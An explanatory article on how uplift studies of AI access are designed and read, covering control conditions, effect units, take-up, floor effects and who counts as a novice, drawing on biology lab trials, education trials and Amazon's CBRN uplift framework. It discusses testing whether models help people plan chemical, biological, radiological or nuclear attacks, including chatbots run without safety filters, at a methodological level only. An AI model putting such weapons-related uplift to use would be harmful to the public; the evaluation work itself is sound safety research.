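# Choosing the comparison population when measuring AI uplift

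## What an uplift study compares

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Some participants work with the AI, others do the same work without it, and the researchers compare the results. *Uplift* is the difference in performance that the access causes for a specified group of people, compared with a specified alternative. AI companies and governments draw on such studies when they decide how to release and regulate new models, and schools and aid programmes can use them to choose tools. The difference can be negative, although the word "uplift" suggests improvement. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study from the research institute RAND, calls the term a misnomer for that reason.

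METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a trial that set out to answer whether a chatbot can help someone do laboratory biology that they could not do before. Worded that way, the question has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify who the person is or what help they would have without the chatbot. A trained virologist could already do the work. Someone who has never held a pipette probably could not, but that depends on whether they have other help, such as a textbook, a video or a colleague at the next bench.

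For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices (people with little training in the field), about four-fifths of them undergraduates. The novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and messaging. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with chatbots and 5 of the 76 without.

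These novices, with these chatbots, completed the sequence no more often than similar novices who had the open internet. That is a narrower finding than "chatbots don't help novices in the lab". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so a comparison group without video might well have done worse, which would have made the same chatbots look better.

### Two possible outcomes for each person

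In the potential outcomes framework from statistics, each person has two possible results on the task. Y1 is the result they would get with the AI. Y0, the *counterfactual*, is the result the same person would get without the AI but with whatever else they have, which is rarely nothing.

The uplift for one person is Y1 − Y0. Nobody can observe it directly, because someone who has learned a task with a chatbot cannot go back and learn it afresh without one. An average over many people is easier to get at:

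average uplift = mean of (Y1 − Y0) = mean of Y1 − mean of Y0

Both means are taken over the same stated population. A randomized trial assigns the AI at random, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, such as talent, motivation and schooling. The AI group's average result then estimates the mean of Y1 for everyone in the trial, and the other group's average estimates the mean of Y0. Subtracting the second average from the first estimates the average uplift.

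The choice of population affects both Y0 and Y1. If working biologists replace the novices, Y0 rises because biologists can do much of the work unaided. Y1 also changes because biologists ask a chatbot different questions and catch more of its mistakes. The two changes may not cancel out, and people who already succeed 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points.

Y1 also depends on both the person and the model. METR makes this point about the laboratory trial, where 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. The models were also a limitation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, while a 2026 model did better. Repeating the trial with the same kind of novices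 but newer models could therefore produce a different result.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two education studies, led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, that show why researchers randomize. One followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose schools had introduced an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. But keener students may have practised more, and they might have scored just as well without the tutor, so comparing students by how much they used it cannot show whether the tutor raised their scores.

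In the other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned university instructors to teach their courses with or without an AI tutor. Final grades fell in the courses with the tutor, so the estimated uplift was negative. The trial covered 2,379 students but randomized only 30 instructors, so the estimate is less certain than the number of students suggests.

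Even with randomization, the subtraction assumes that "with AI" and "without AI" stay fixed and separate during the study. Paskov and colleagues point out that this assumption may not hold for AI systems, because a company may update the model halfway through or members of the comparison group may use a chatbot on their own. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

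### The people, the control condition and the baseline

The phrase "compared with people without AI" runs three choices together.

One choice is whom to test. The participants may differ from the *target population*, the people whom the decision concerns. Barshay reports that Maryland's provost wanted evidence before giving the tutor to all 40,000 students. Undergraduates at the same university are fairly close to that population. The participants in the laboratory trial are much further from theirs, because the worry about AI and viruses is not about undergraduates in a supervised study.

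The *control condition* is what the comparison group in a study may use, and it determines Y0. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that control conditions vary widely, from basic internet search to help from human experts.

The *baseline* is the reference point against which people judge uplift across studies, over time or in a policy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, notes that some writers use "baseline" to mean the control group, while others use it to mean a test of the same participants before the study begins. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the baseline from the control condition, and readers should make the same distinction when interpreting a result.

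A trial's control condition can be sound and still be the wrong comparison for a particular school. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned students to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Assignment raised achievement by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, but the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without any AI. A school with no practice software can read the result as the benefit of the whole package, but a school that already uses Khan Academy needs to know what the AI adds, which may be close to nothing.

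One way to check that a claim has all its parts is to put it into a template. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supplies one with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the counterfactual and the period. The laboratory result fits this template. Among 153 mostly undergraduate novices, 5.2% of those assigned to chatbots plus the internet completed the core laboratory tasks over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with 6.6% of those assigned to the internet alone. The claim "AI gives novices no uplift in biology" leaves most of the slots empty.

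### Points, ratios and standard deviations

Studies report uplift in three main units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

A difference in *percentage points* is one percentage subtracted from another. In the laboratory trial's cell culture task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference of 13.5 points. A *ratio* divides one rate by the other, giving about 1.25 here. When success is rare, a large ratio can correspond to a small difference in points. Success rates double in a rise from 1% to 2% and in a rise from 40% to 80%, but the first adds 1 point and the second adds 40.

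Ratios also become very uncertain when success rates are low. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with chatbots cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence. This is close to a *floor effect*, where a task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds and any real difference is hard to detect. The researchers therefore also tracked intermediate steps, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of 22.

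Researchers usually measure effects on test scores and grades in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit of spread that lets them compare results from different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one SD would lift a student from the middle of the group to above about 84% of it. Effects in education are much smaller. The Khanmigo gain was 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The drop in grades at Maryland was 0.37 SD where the trial could compare sections of the same course. Across all courses it was 0.29 SD, but the evidence for that figure is weaker.

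A standard deviation (SD) measures the spread of scores in a particular group. A gain of five marks is a larger fraction of an SD among students with similar scores than among students who range from failing to excellent. If a study uses the SD of its own sample, the choice of participants also affects the reported uplift, even if every student gains the same five marks.

### Offering a tool and using it

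People often don't use the tools they are given. *Take-up* is the share of people offered an AI tool who use it. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) gave elementary students an AI reading platform and set aside session time for it. Nearly half of the students left to use it independently never did. Education researchers call the general pattern the "five-percent problem", after the rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use educational software as directed.

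The share of students who use a tool depends heavily on what counts as use. Half of the Arizona students used Goblins if use means two problems a week, but Barshay notes that only 6 percent did if it means half an hour a week. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that 96 percent of students opened a conversation with Khanmigo at some point, but the typical student sent it nothing on two out of three practice days.

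Low take-up splits "the effect of the AI" into two quantities. The *effect of offering* is the average change among everyone given access, including those who never open the tool. Statisticians call it the intent-to-treat effect. The *effect of use* is the average change among those who use the tool because they have access, or the complier average causal effect. In the simplest case, where nobody in the control group can get the tool, the two are linked:

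effect of offering = take-up × effect of use

Suppose 40% of the people offered a tool use it and gain 10 points each. The average gain across everyone offered it is then 4 points, and dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10. This works only if the offer has no effect on people who don't use the tool. That is doubtful in a classroom, where a teacher may change the lessons for everybody once an AI tutor is available.

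Arguments over the same trial use both the effect of assignment and the effect of use. Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation, about twice the effect of assignment. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, uses 0.14 as his main figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, though Khan Academy had no part in the study. Both numbers are valid, but a school district paying for access should expect something nearer the smaller one unless it can also change how students behave. The effect of use is more relevant for a person determined to use a tool, which would include most people planning to misuse it.

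A comparison of only the participants who stayed to the end is easily mistaken for the effect of using a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among those 128, cell culture success was 79.7% with chatbots and 62.5% without, a statistically significant gap, whereas the gap among all 153 fell just short of significance. But attending sessions is not the same as using a chatbot, and people may drop out of the two groups for different reasons, which weakens the protection that randomization gave. In this trial 64 people stayed in each group, which is reassuring but does not show that the same kinds of people stayed.

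### Who commissions the studies, and who takes part

Researchers can use this method to study misuse or benefit. In both cases they estimate Y1 − Y0, but a large value is desirable only when they are studying benefit. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews looked at worst-case misuse in some capacity.

AI developers commission both kinds of work. They test whether their models could help with weapons, and they also study the use of AI in education. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports an experiment with Bocconi University on how ChatGPT affected the work of more than 1,000 students. Governments are mostly interested in uplift because of security, while economists and aid programmes ask about income, health and schooling. J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials of antipoverty programmes, funds evaluations of AI through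 *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)*, with a particular interest in people in poverty. Trials can be expensive. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million, and METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for more trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them.

Organizations do not always mean the same thing by "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with bad actors and harmful tasks. In a 2024 document, OpenAI applied the term to improvements between model versions, with no human participants.

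The people tested are a narrower group than this range of sponsors might suggest. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025, 14 of them at US institutions. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized trials, and biology was the most common subject. The median study had 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Striking results can come from small samples. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. The study used 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds for the coding tasks.

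A trial of 110 people, with about 55 in each group, has the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about half an SD, or about 27 percentage points on a task that half the participants complete. The trial would be too small to detect the Khanmigo effect. It would also be too small to detect most differences between kinds of participant, because each subgroup has even fewer people.

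In most of the 16 studies, researchers used convenience samples, recruiting people they could easily reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. This recruitment tends to find people who are already online and comfortable with written instructions.

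## How the choice of user changes the measured uplift

Most studies recruit people who are already online and read easily, which can affect the measured uplift if a chatbot helps some people more than others. Suppose researchers measure how much one AI assistant helps four groups of people claim a government grant. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI, among users | Gain in points | Ratio |
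|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent graduates | 70% | 80% | 10 | 1.14 |
| B: people with little schooling | 30% | 60% | 30 | 2 |
| C: people with no earlier internet access, reached by phone | 5% | 35% | 30 | 7 |
| D: local-language users | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 |

Everyone in groups A, B and D uses the assistant. In group C only 40% do, so the effect of offering it there is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

The ranking of the groups depends on the measure. Among those who use the assistant, people with little schooling and people new to the internet both gain 30 points. Measured as a ratio, people new to the internet gain by far the most. Measured by the effect of offering the assistant, they gain much less than people with little schooling and only slightly more than graduates. An agency that can give the assistant to only one group and wants the most extra successful claims should choose people with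 little schooling. If it chose by ratio alone, it would pick people new to the internet and get 12 extra successful claims per hundred people instead of 30.

People who do badly without AI don't necessarily gain the most from it. In the example, the local-language users do worse without AI than the people with little schooling but gain only a third as much from it, because the assistant is assumed to work poorly in their language.

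A study of graduates alone would report an uplift of 10 points, and a study that mixed all four groups would report an average that depends on how many people it recruited from each.

### Why points and ratios disagree

The graduates and the local-language users both gain 10 points, but their ratios differ because they start from different success rates. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if both the treatment and the group characteristic affect the outcome, the effect will differ between groups in points, as a ratio, or both. A researcher who finds that uplift "does not depend on schooling" therefore has to say whether this is true of the point gain or the ratio.

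Claims about gaps between groups have the same problem. The graduates lead the local-language users by 50 points both with and without AI. But they are 3.5 times as likely to succeed without AI and about 2.7 times as likely with it. A researcher could truthfully report either that AI left the gap unchanged or that AI narrowed it.

Ratios also change when researchers count failures instead of successes. The assistant cuts failures by 43% among people with little schooling, 33% among graduates and 32% among people new to the internet. This last group had the sevenfold gain in successes but now ranks third, just behind the graduates. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes this problem for the presence or absence of disease and advises decision-makers to use one definition throughout. A difference in percentage points is the same size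 whether researchers count successes or failures.

Some studies report an *odds ratio*, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its main result that novices with chatbots were "4.16×" more accurate, but the confidence interval beside that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by 12 or 13 points, from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 5% starting rate to 18%, which is consistent with those figures, but most readers will take "4.16 times more accurate" to mean a rise to about 21%.

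The choice of figure can also change what readers conclude. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a gap in death rates between two populations had grown or shrunk. When people saw only the raw rates, their judgements tended to match the absolute measure. When one measure showed the gap growing and the other showed it shrinking, people who also saw the relative measure were more likely to change their judgement.

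Percentage points are the better guide for most practical decisions, because multiplying them by the number of people gives the number of extra successes. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* makes this case for medicine, where clinicians and policy makers want to prevent as many deaths as possible. But Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) noted in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* that researchers had not agreed on which measure is more meaningful. *Variations in relative health inequalities* draws on their work to argue that both measures can be useful if the reader also knows the overall level of the outcome. An uplift study can meet that condition by reporting the success rates with and without AI for every group.

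A safety threshold also has to express uplift as either a difference in points or a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's method for testing whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Under this method, uplift is material only if it is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the metric's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 points, so a rise from 1% to 8% would fall short even though it is an eightfold increase. The paper also lists results of 2.53 and 1.70 times from Anthropic's tests of two Claude models. Checking those results against Amazon's threshold would require the underlying scores.

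### Reaching, understanding and acting

A simple model helps to explain why gains differ so much between people. To succeed at a task, a person has to reach the relevant information, understand it and act on it. Let *r* be the chance of reaching the information, *u* the chance of understanding it once reached, and *a* the chance of acting correctly once the person understands. Then:

chance of success = r × u × a

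Suppose AI changes only r and u. It finds the rules for the grant and explains them, but the person still has to gather the documents, fill in the form and submit it. Writing 0 for "without AI" and 1 for "with AI":

uplift = a(r1u1 − r0u0)

Here are three invented users:

| User | a | r × u without AI | r × u with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
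| Least skilled | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.5% | 4% | 3.5 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 20% | 42.5% | 22.5 |
| Most skilled | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 85.5% | 90.25% | 4.75 |

Uplift is largest for users of middling skill, who have something to learn from the AI and a fair chance of carrying it out. The least skilled users learn by far the most but can rarely use what they learn. The most skilled users already knew nearly all of it, so the AI adds little even though they can act on almost anything.

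The peak doesn't depend on these numbers. Let a single skill level *s*, between 0 and 1, stand for both a and r0u0, and suppose AI raises r × u to 1 for everyone. The uplift is then s(1 − s), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 25 points when s = 0.5.

Uplift measured as a ratio has no peak. Because a appears in both success rates, it cancels, leaving r1u1 / r0u0. The ratios for the three users are 8, 2.1 and 1.06, and the least skilled user has the largest. A researcher who reports only the ratio therefore leaves out the step that stops this user from succeeding.

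Gupta and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify testing only people with a little relevant training. They argue that people with none cannot turn a model's guidance into action, while experts could already do the work. The argument about untrained people concerns gains per person, and small gains can still add up if the group is very large. They also claim that including experts would inflate the measured effect, which looks wrong for a controlled study because experts would raise the scores of both the AI group and the control group. If experts gain little from the model, including them would lower the average uplift.

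A different user gains most if AI also raises a. An *AI agent*, a system that carries out steps itself, might fill in and submit the grant form. Suppose it raises a to 0.9 for anyone below that level. The least skilled user goes from 0.5% to 72%, a gain of 71.5 points. The middle user gains 56.5 points, and the most skilled user still gains 4.75. When the system carries out most of the steps, everyone ends up with a similar result, so the people who started lowest gain most.

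The peak in the middle also requires that people who are good at acting are good at finding and understanding information. A mechanic who reads poorly might have a = 0.95, with r × u rising from 0.1 to 0.8 when an assistant explains a repair aloud. That person would gain 66.5 points, more than anyone in the table. So "low-skilled" is too vague a label for choosing participants, and a study designer needs to know which steps participants find hard.

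### When nearly everyone fails or succeeds

Under the same model, a trial is likely to miss a real effect when its participants are at either end of the skill range. At the low end there is a *floor effect*. With 100 people like the least skilled user in each group, a researcher should expect about four successes with AI and none or one without. At the high end there is a *ceiling effect*, because the task is so easy for the participants that they have little room to improve.

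By a conventional calculation, a study needs roughly 65 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference for the middle user, 300 for the least skilled and 740 for the most skilled. A study with 110 participants, the median that Paskov and colleagues found, has a fair chance of detecting uplift among middle users but will usually miss it among the least and most skilled. A result of "no significant uplift" among beginners or experts may therefore reflect how difficult the task is for them.

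Researchers may not anticipate a floor effect. When planning their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of novices with the internet and 40.4% of those with chatbots would complete the core tasks. A companion survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Fewer than 7% of each group completed them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and they now suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

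The floor also limited what they could learn about differences between users. They checked whether uplift varied with nonverbal reasoning or with prior experience of biology or chatbots, but only for cell culture, because the later tasks had too few successes. They found no clear differences. This is weak evidence that such differences don't exist, because few participants had much biology experience (84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale).

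A ceiling can also hide the gap between strong and weak participants. If AI lifts everybody to full marks, their scores will match even if the strong participants produced better work than the test could record. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found larger gains among less educated adults. They checked for this problem and found that scores with AI remained spread out.

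### Interacting steps and wrong advice

The help people get from a chatbot depends on what they ask and which answers they accept, but multiplying r, u and a treats AI's contribution as the same for everyone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, chatbots alone scored 0.492 on a test of molecular biology, while novices using chatbots scored 0.253, about half as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with chatbots scored higher (0.278) than the best model alone (0.211), so human involvement doesn't always lower the score.

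The steps can also affect each other. Trying a repair and seeing it fail teaches the user something, which raises u for the next attempt. A user who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one may act confidently on the bad one.

That last possibility can make uplift negative. If a skilled user with a = 0.95 trusts a faulty assistant and r × u falls from 0.9 to 0.7, success drops by 19 points. A user whose success rate starts at 5% can lose at most 5 points, so a trial with beginners may not show that a tool gives harmful advice.

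Hong and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the molecular cloning task. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the chatbots first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

### Published models of AI and skill gaps

Economists and computer scientists have built more careful models of when AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. They partly agree with the simple model above, but they measure different outcomes.

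The closest match to its argument about the mix of skills is *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025). In the paper's main example, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills in the two tasks. Workers hand a task to the AI only when the AI is better at that task than they are. Suppose a strong worker has skill 4 in both tasks and a weak worker has skill 1 in both (these numbers are invented too). Their outputs are 4 and 1, a gap of 3. An AI with skill 4 in the first task raises the weak worker's output to 2 and leaves the strong worker's at 4, so the gap falls to 2. An AI with skill 16 in that task raises the weak worker's output to 4 and the strong worker's to 8, so the gap grows to 4.

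The gap first narrows because only the weak worker uses the AI. It widens later because both use it, and the strong worker is still better at the task that the AI cannot do. An experiment that finds a narrowing gap today therefore doesn't establish that a better AI will narrow it further. But the widening is again a matter of units. The strong worker produced four times as much as the weak one at first, and produces twice as much with either version of the AI. (Benzell and Myers do use the term "relative inequality", but for them it means the signed difference in output, not a ratio.)

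The result changes if the workers have opposite strengths. Automating the task at which the stronger worker is worse helps that worker first, and the gap widens from the start. In the estimates Benzell and Myers review, the correlation between mathematical and verbal skills is about 0.7, while the correlation between cognitive and manual skills ranges from −0.4 to 0.1. The lower estimates cast doubt on the peak in the middle for manual work, because the people who understand the instructions best may not be the best at carrying them out. Also, if firms hire people of similar overall ability, those who are weaker at one task will tend to be stronger at another, so a trial inside one firm can give the opposite result from a trial in the general population.

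Of the experiments that Benzell and Myers list, seven found that AI reduced inequality between workers, in jobs such as customer support and coding, and three found that it increased inequality, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. In one of these three, a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business assistant helped those who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly, according to Cruces and colleagues. Benzell and Myers's model cannot explain cases where people did worse with AI, because it assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are.

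*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) divides each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out. This resembles the split between understanding and acting, but the paper's main examples average errors instead of multiplying them, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A job succeeds if the overall error stays below a threshold, and small improvements near that threshold have large effects. In one simulation, raising a worker's decision ability from 0.492 to 0.513 raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. This is another reason to expect uplift to peak in the middle of the ability range, since people who just miss the threshold gain a lot, while people who miss it by a wide margin or already meet it gain little. The chance of success rises more gradually when something like tiredness affects all of a worker's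 skills at once.

Celis and colleagues also derive conditions under which AI closes the gap between two workers who decide equally well but differ in how well they carry out the work. In those cases, the AI supplies the skill the weaker worker lacks, as the agent does for the least skilled user above.

Other models include how users react to the AI. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), people choose how much effort to make. If an AI gets better at the work but fails as often as before, they may reduce their effort so much that their average output falls. Over time, differences in the ability to check the AI's answers can split a population into a high-skilled and a low-skilled group. Aouad and colleagues also describe a model of an AI-powered service that contradicts the idea that uplift peaks at medium experience. Beginners gain by relying on the AI and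 experts gain by adapting to it, while people with medium experience don't benefit.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) finds that AI that can only advise people benefits the least knowledgeable most, whereas AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. This seems to conflict with the prediction that agents help the least skilled most, but the paper looks at income after the whole labour market has adjusted. If an agent can complete a task for someone with no training, it can also complete it for that person's employer, who may then pay less for the work. An uplift study would record a large gain for this person but not the lower wage.

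## Deciding who takes part in misuse studies

People who plan attacks don't volunteer for research, so misuse studies have to recruit other people in their place. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) call a truly representative sample for this kind of study "probably impossible" in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten of its employees.

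Researchers can write entry rules that define a novice. A rule may limit how much people have studied, how much hands-on experience they have, or both. Four studies use different rules.

| Study | Who could take part | Who did | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | In most domains, people with at least one college course but no degree in the subject | 527 people, recruited through universities and social media | Written attack plans |
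| Hong and colleagues | Adults with enough English to follow written protocols and at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques | 153 people in the Boston area | Laboratory tasks |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | People who reported little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 10 people for written tasks and 47 with technical backgrounds for coding tasks | Answers and code |
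| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology | 10 people | One laboratory procedure |

The same person can count as a novice in one study and not in another. A biology graduate who had only attended lectures could have joined the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but Amazon excluded anyone with a biology degree from its biology group. A film graduate with no science courses could also have joined the laboratory trial, but would have known too little for Amazon's biology group. When two studies report different results for "novices", they may have tested different kinds of people.

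### Amazon's minimum and maximum

Gupta and colleagues give the most detailed entry rules of the four. Their framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a separate minimum and maximum for each. For the first three, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in a related subject, and an advanced high school class counted. They could be partway through a degree in the subject but not have finished it.

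The maximum also applies to "equivalent" professional or hobby experience. The minimum lists only courses, so a skilled technician who learned entirely on the job would not meet it.

In the nuclear domain, participants need no prior coursework and may have taken up to two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues reason that an introductory nuclear science course teaches little that is relevant to the main risk, so people with a little training and people with none are effectively the same group.

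Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered and answered questions about their studies and their experience with chatbots, and the team then checked each person by hand. The 527 who took part fell into three groups:

- One group wrote a plan using ordinary web search, then returned on a second day to revise it with the AI model.
- Another group wrote a plan using web search and did not return.
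- The last group had the model from the start.

Subject experts scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. Comparing the plans from the first day shows how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch, and comparing the first group's two versions shows how much it helps them improve one. Amazon counts uplift as material only if both comparisons pass its test, which happened only in the radiological domain. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters. When the test was repeated, the model was below the thresholds.

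In the comparison of revised plans, nobody spent a second day revising with web search only, so some of the improvement may come from four more hours of work. Requiring both comparisons to pass reduces this problem, since extra time cannot explain a gap between groups on the first day.

### Whether untrained people can be left out

Gupta and colleagues doubt that people with no relevant training could act on the model's guidance. They also argue that such people would face so many successive obstacles that even a very capable model would add little risk.

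Obstacles compound when a person must succeed at every step of a project. Suppose a project has six steps (the numbers here are invented). An untrained person has a 10% chance at each step, and AI raises it to 20%. Their chance of finishing rises from 1 in a million to 64 in a million. A partly trained person goes from 50% to 60% at each step, and their chance of finishing rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. The partly trained person's chance of finishing increases by almost 500 times as much. Untrained people would therefore have to outnumber partly trained people by about 500 to 1 to add as much risk, assuming both groups contain the same share of would-be attackers.

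But this assumes that AI helps untrained people only a little at each step. If it raised their chance of completing each step from 10% to 50%, they would finish 1.6% of the time, and their gain would be half that of the partly trained person. An uplift study is meant to measure how much AI helps at each step, so leaving out untrained people because they are expected to gain little assumes part of the result.

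The exclusion is also poorly suited to the outcome Amazon measured, because being unable to act on advice matters when participants have to act, and these participants only wrote plans. Amazon could have tested whether people with no science background write better plans with the model, but it chose not to in three of the four domains.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that novices with chatbots might outperform experts without AI. The ten people who did its written tasks, most of them from non-scientific fields, alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. On a test of virology troubleshooting, their average score (out of 1) was 0.051 without chatbots and 0.277 with them. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 0.222. On a second test about practical work with pathogens, the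 novices scored 0.104 without chatbots and 0.413 with them, and the experts scored 0.310.

These are large gains, but they come from ten people. Asking the same ten people more questions improves the estimate for them but provides little information about anyone else. The researchers call the group "non-STEM", although one member was studying computer science and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. All ten had attended college, and some participants in the study had experience of testing or prompting language models.

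The tasks also required very little beyond getting an answer. About 80% of participants with chatbots asked them for direct answers to key questions. Someone who understands nothing can still gain a lot by copying a good answer. That is real uplift on a written task, but it may disappear when the person has to use the answer.

Most of the 47 people with technical backgrounds did one coding task each, with or without chatbots. On one task, the average score was 0.167 without chatbots and 0.778 with them. On the longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours, the chatbot group scored slightly lower (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the chatbots' advantage. If they are right, much of the gain on other tasks came from help with finding information.

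### Novices in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials are a better test of whether untrained people can act on advice. Hong and colleagues ran the largest, an eight-week trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited people through universities, social media and community events, and gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots before randomly assigning them to groups.

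Participants worked alone, with safety training but no instruction in technique. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to work out how, including which materials to ask for. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The chatbots ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The researchers blocked the comparison group from using AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

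Completion was rare in both groups (5.2% with chatbots and 6.6% without), and this floor effect means the main result is weak evidence about whether chatbots help. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The intermediate results give stronger signs that chatbots helped. In the cell culture task, people with chatbots succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also modelled how far each participant got in the four main tasks, and put the probability that chatbots helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that chatbots multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. On this evidence, chatbots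 probably helped novices get started and make progress, but it is unknown whether they helped novices finish.

The participants were novices in the laboratory, but they were not ordinary members of the public. Everyone who reported their education had at least finished high school. On a test of nonverbal reasoning where the general average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, both groups averaged about 115. (The researchers gave this test at the end, to 127 people, so it may miss many who dropped out.)

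Participants who scored higher on that test tended to have more success at cell culture, but those with more biology experience did not. This is weak evidence against an entry rule that uses a single college course to separate people who can act on advice from people who can't. It also suggests that a sample closer to the general public would have finished even less often, which would have made the floor effect worse.

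### Lack of skill or wrong advice

Novices may have done poorly in the laboratory because they lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly. If that were the whole explanation, better chatbots would make little difference, and a study would lose little by excluding untrained people.

Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested this reading in November 2026 on the molecular cloning task. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, and then do the work by hand. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the chatbot group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

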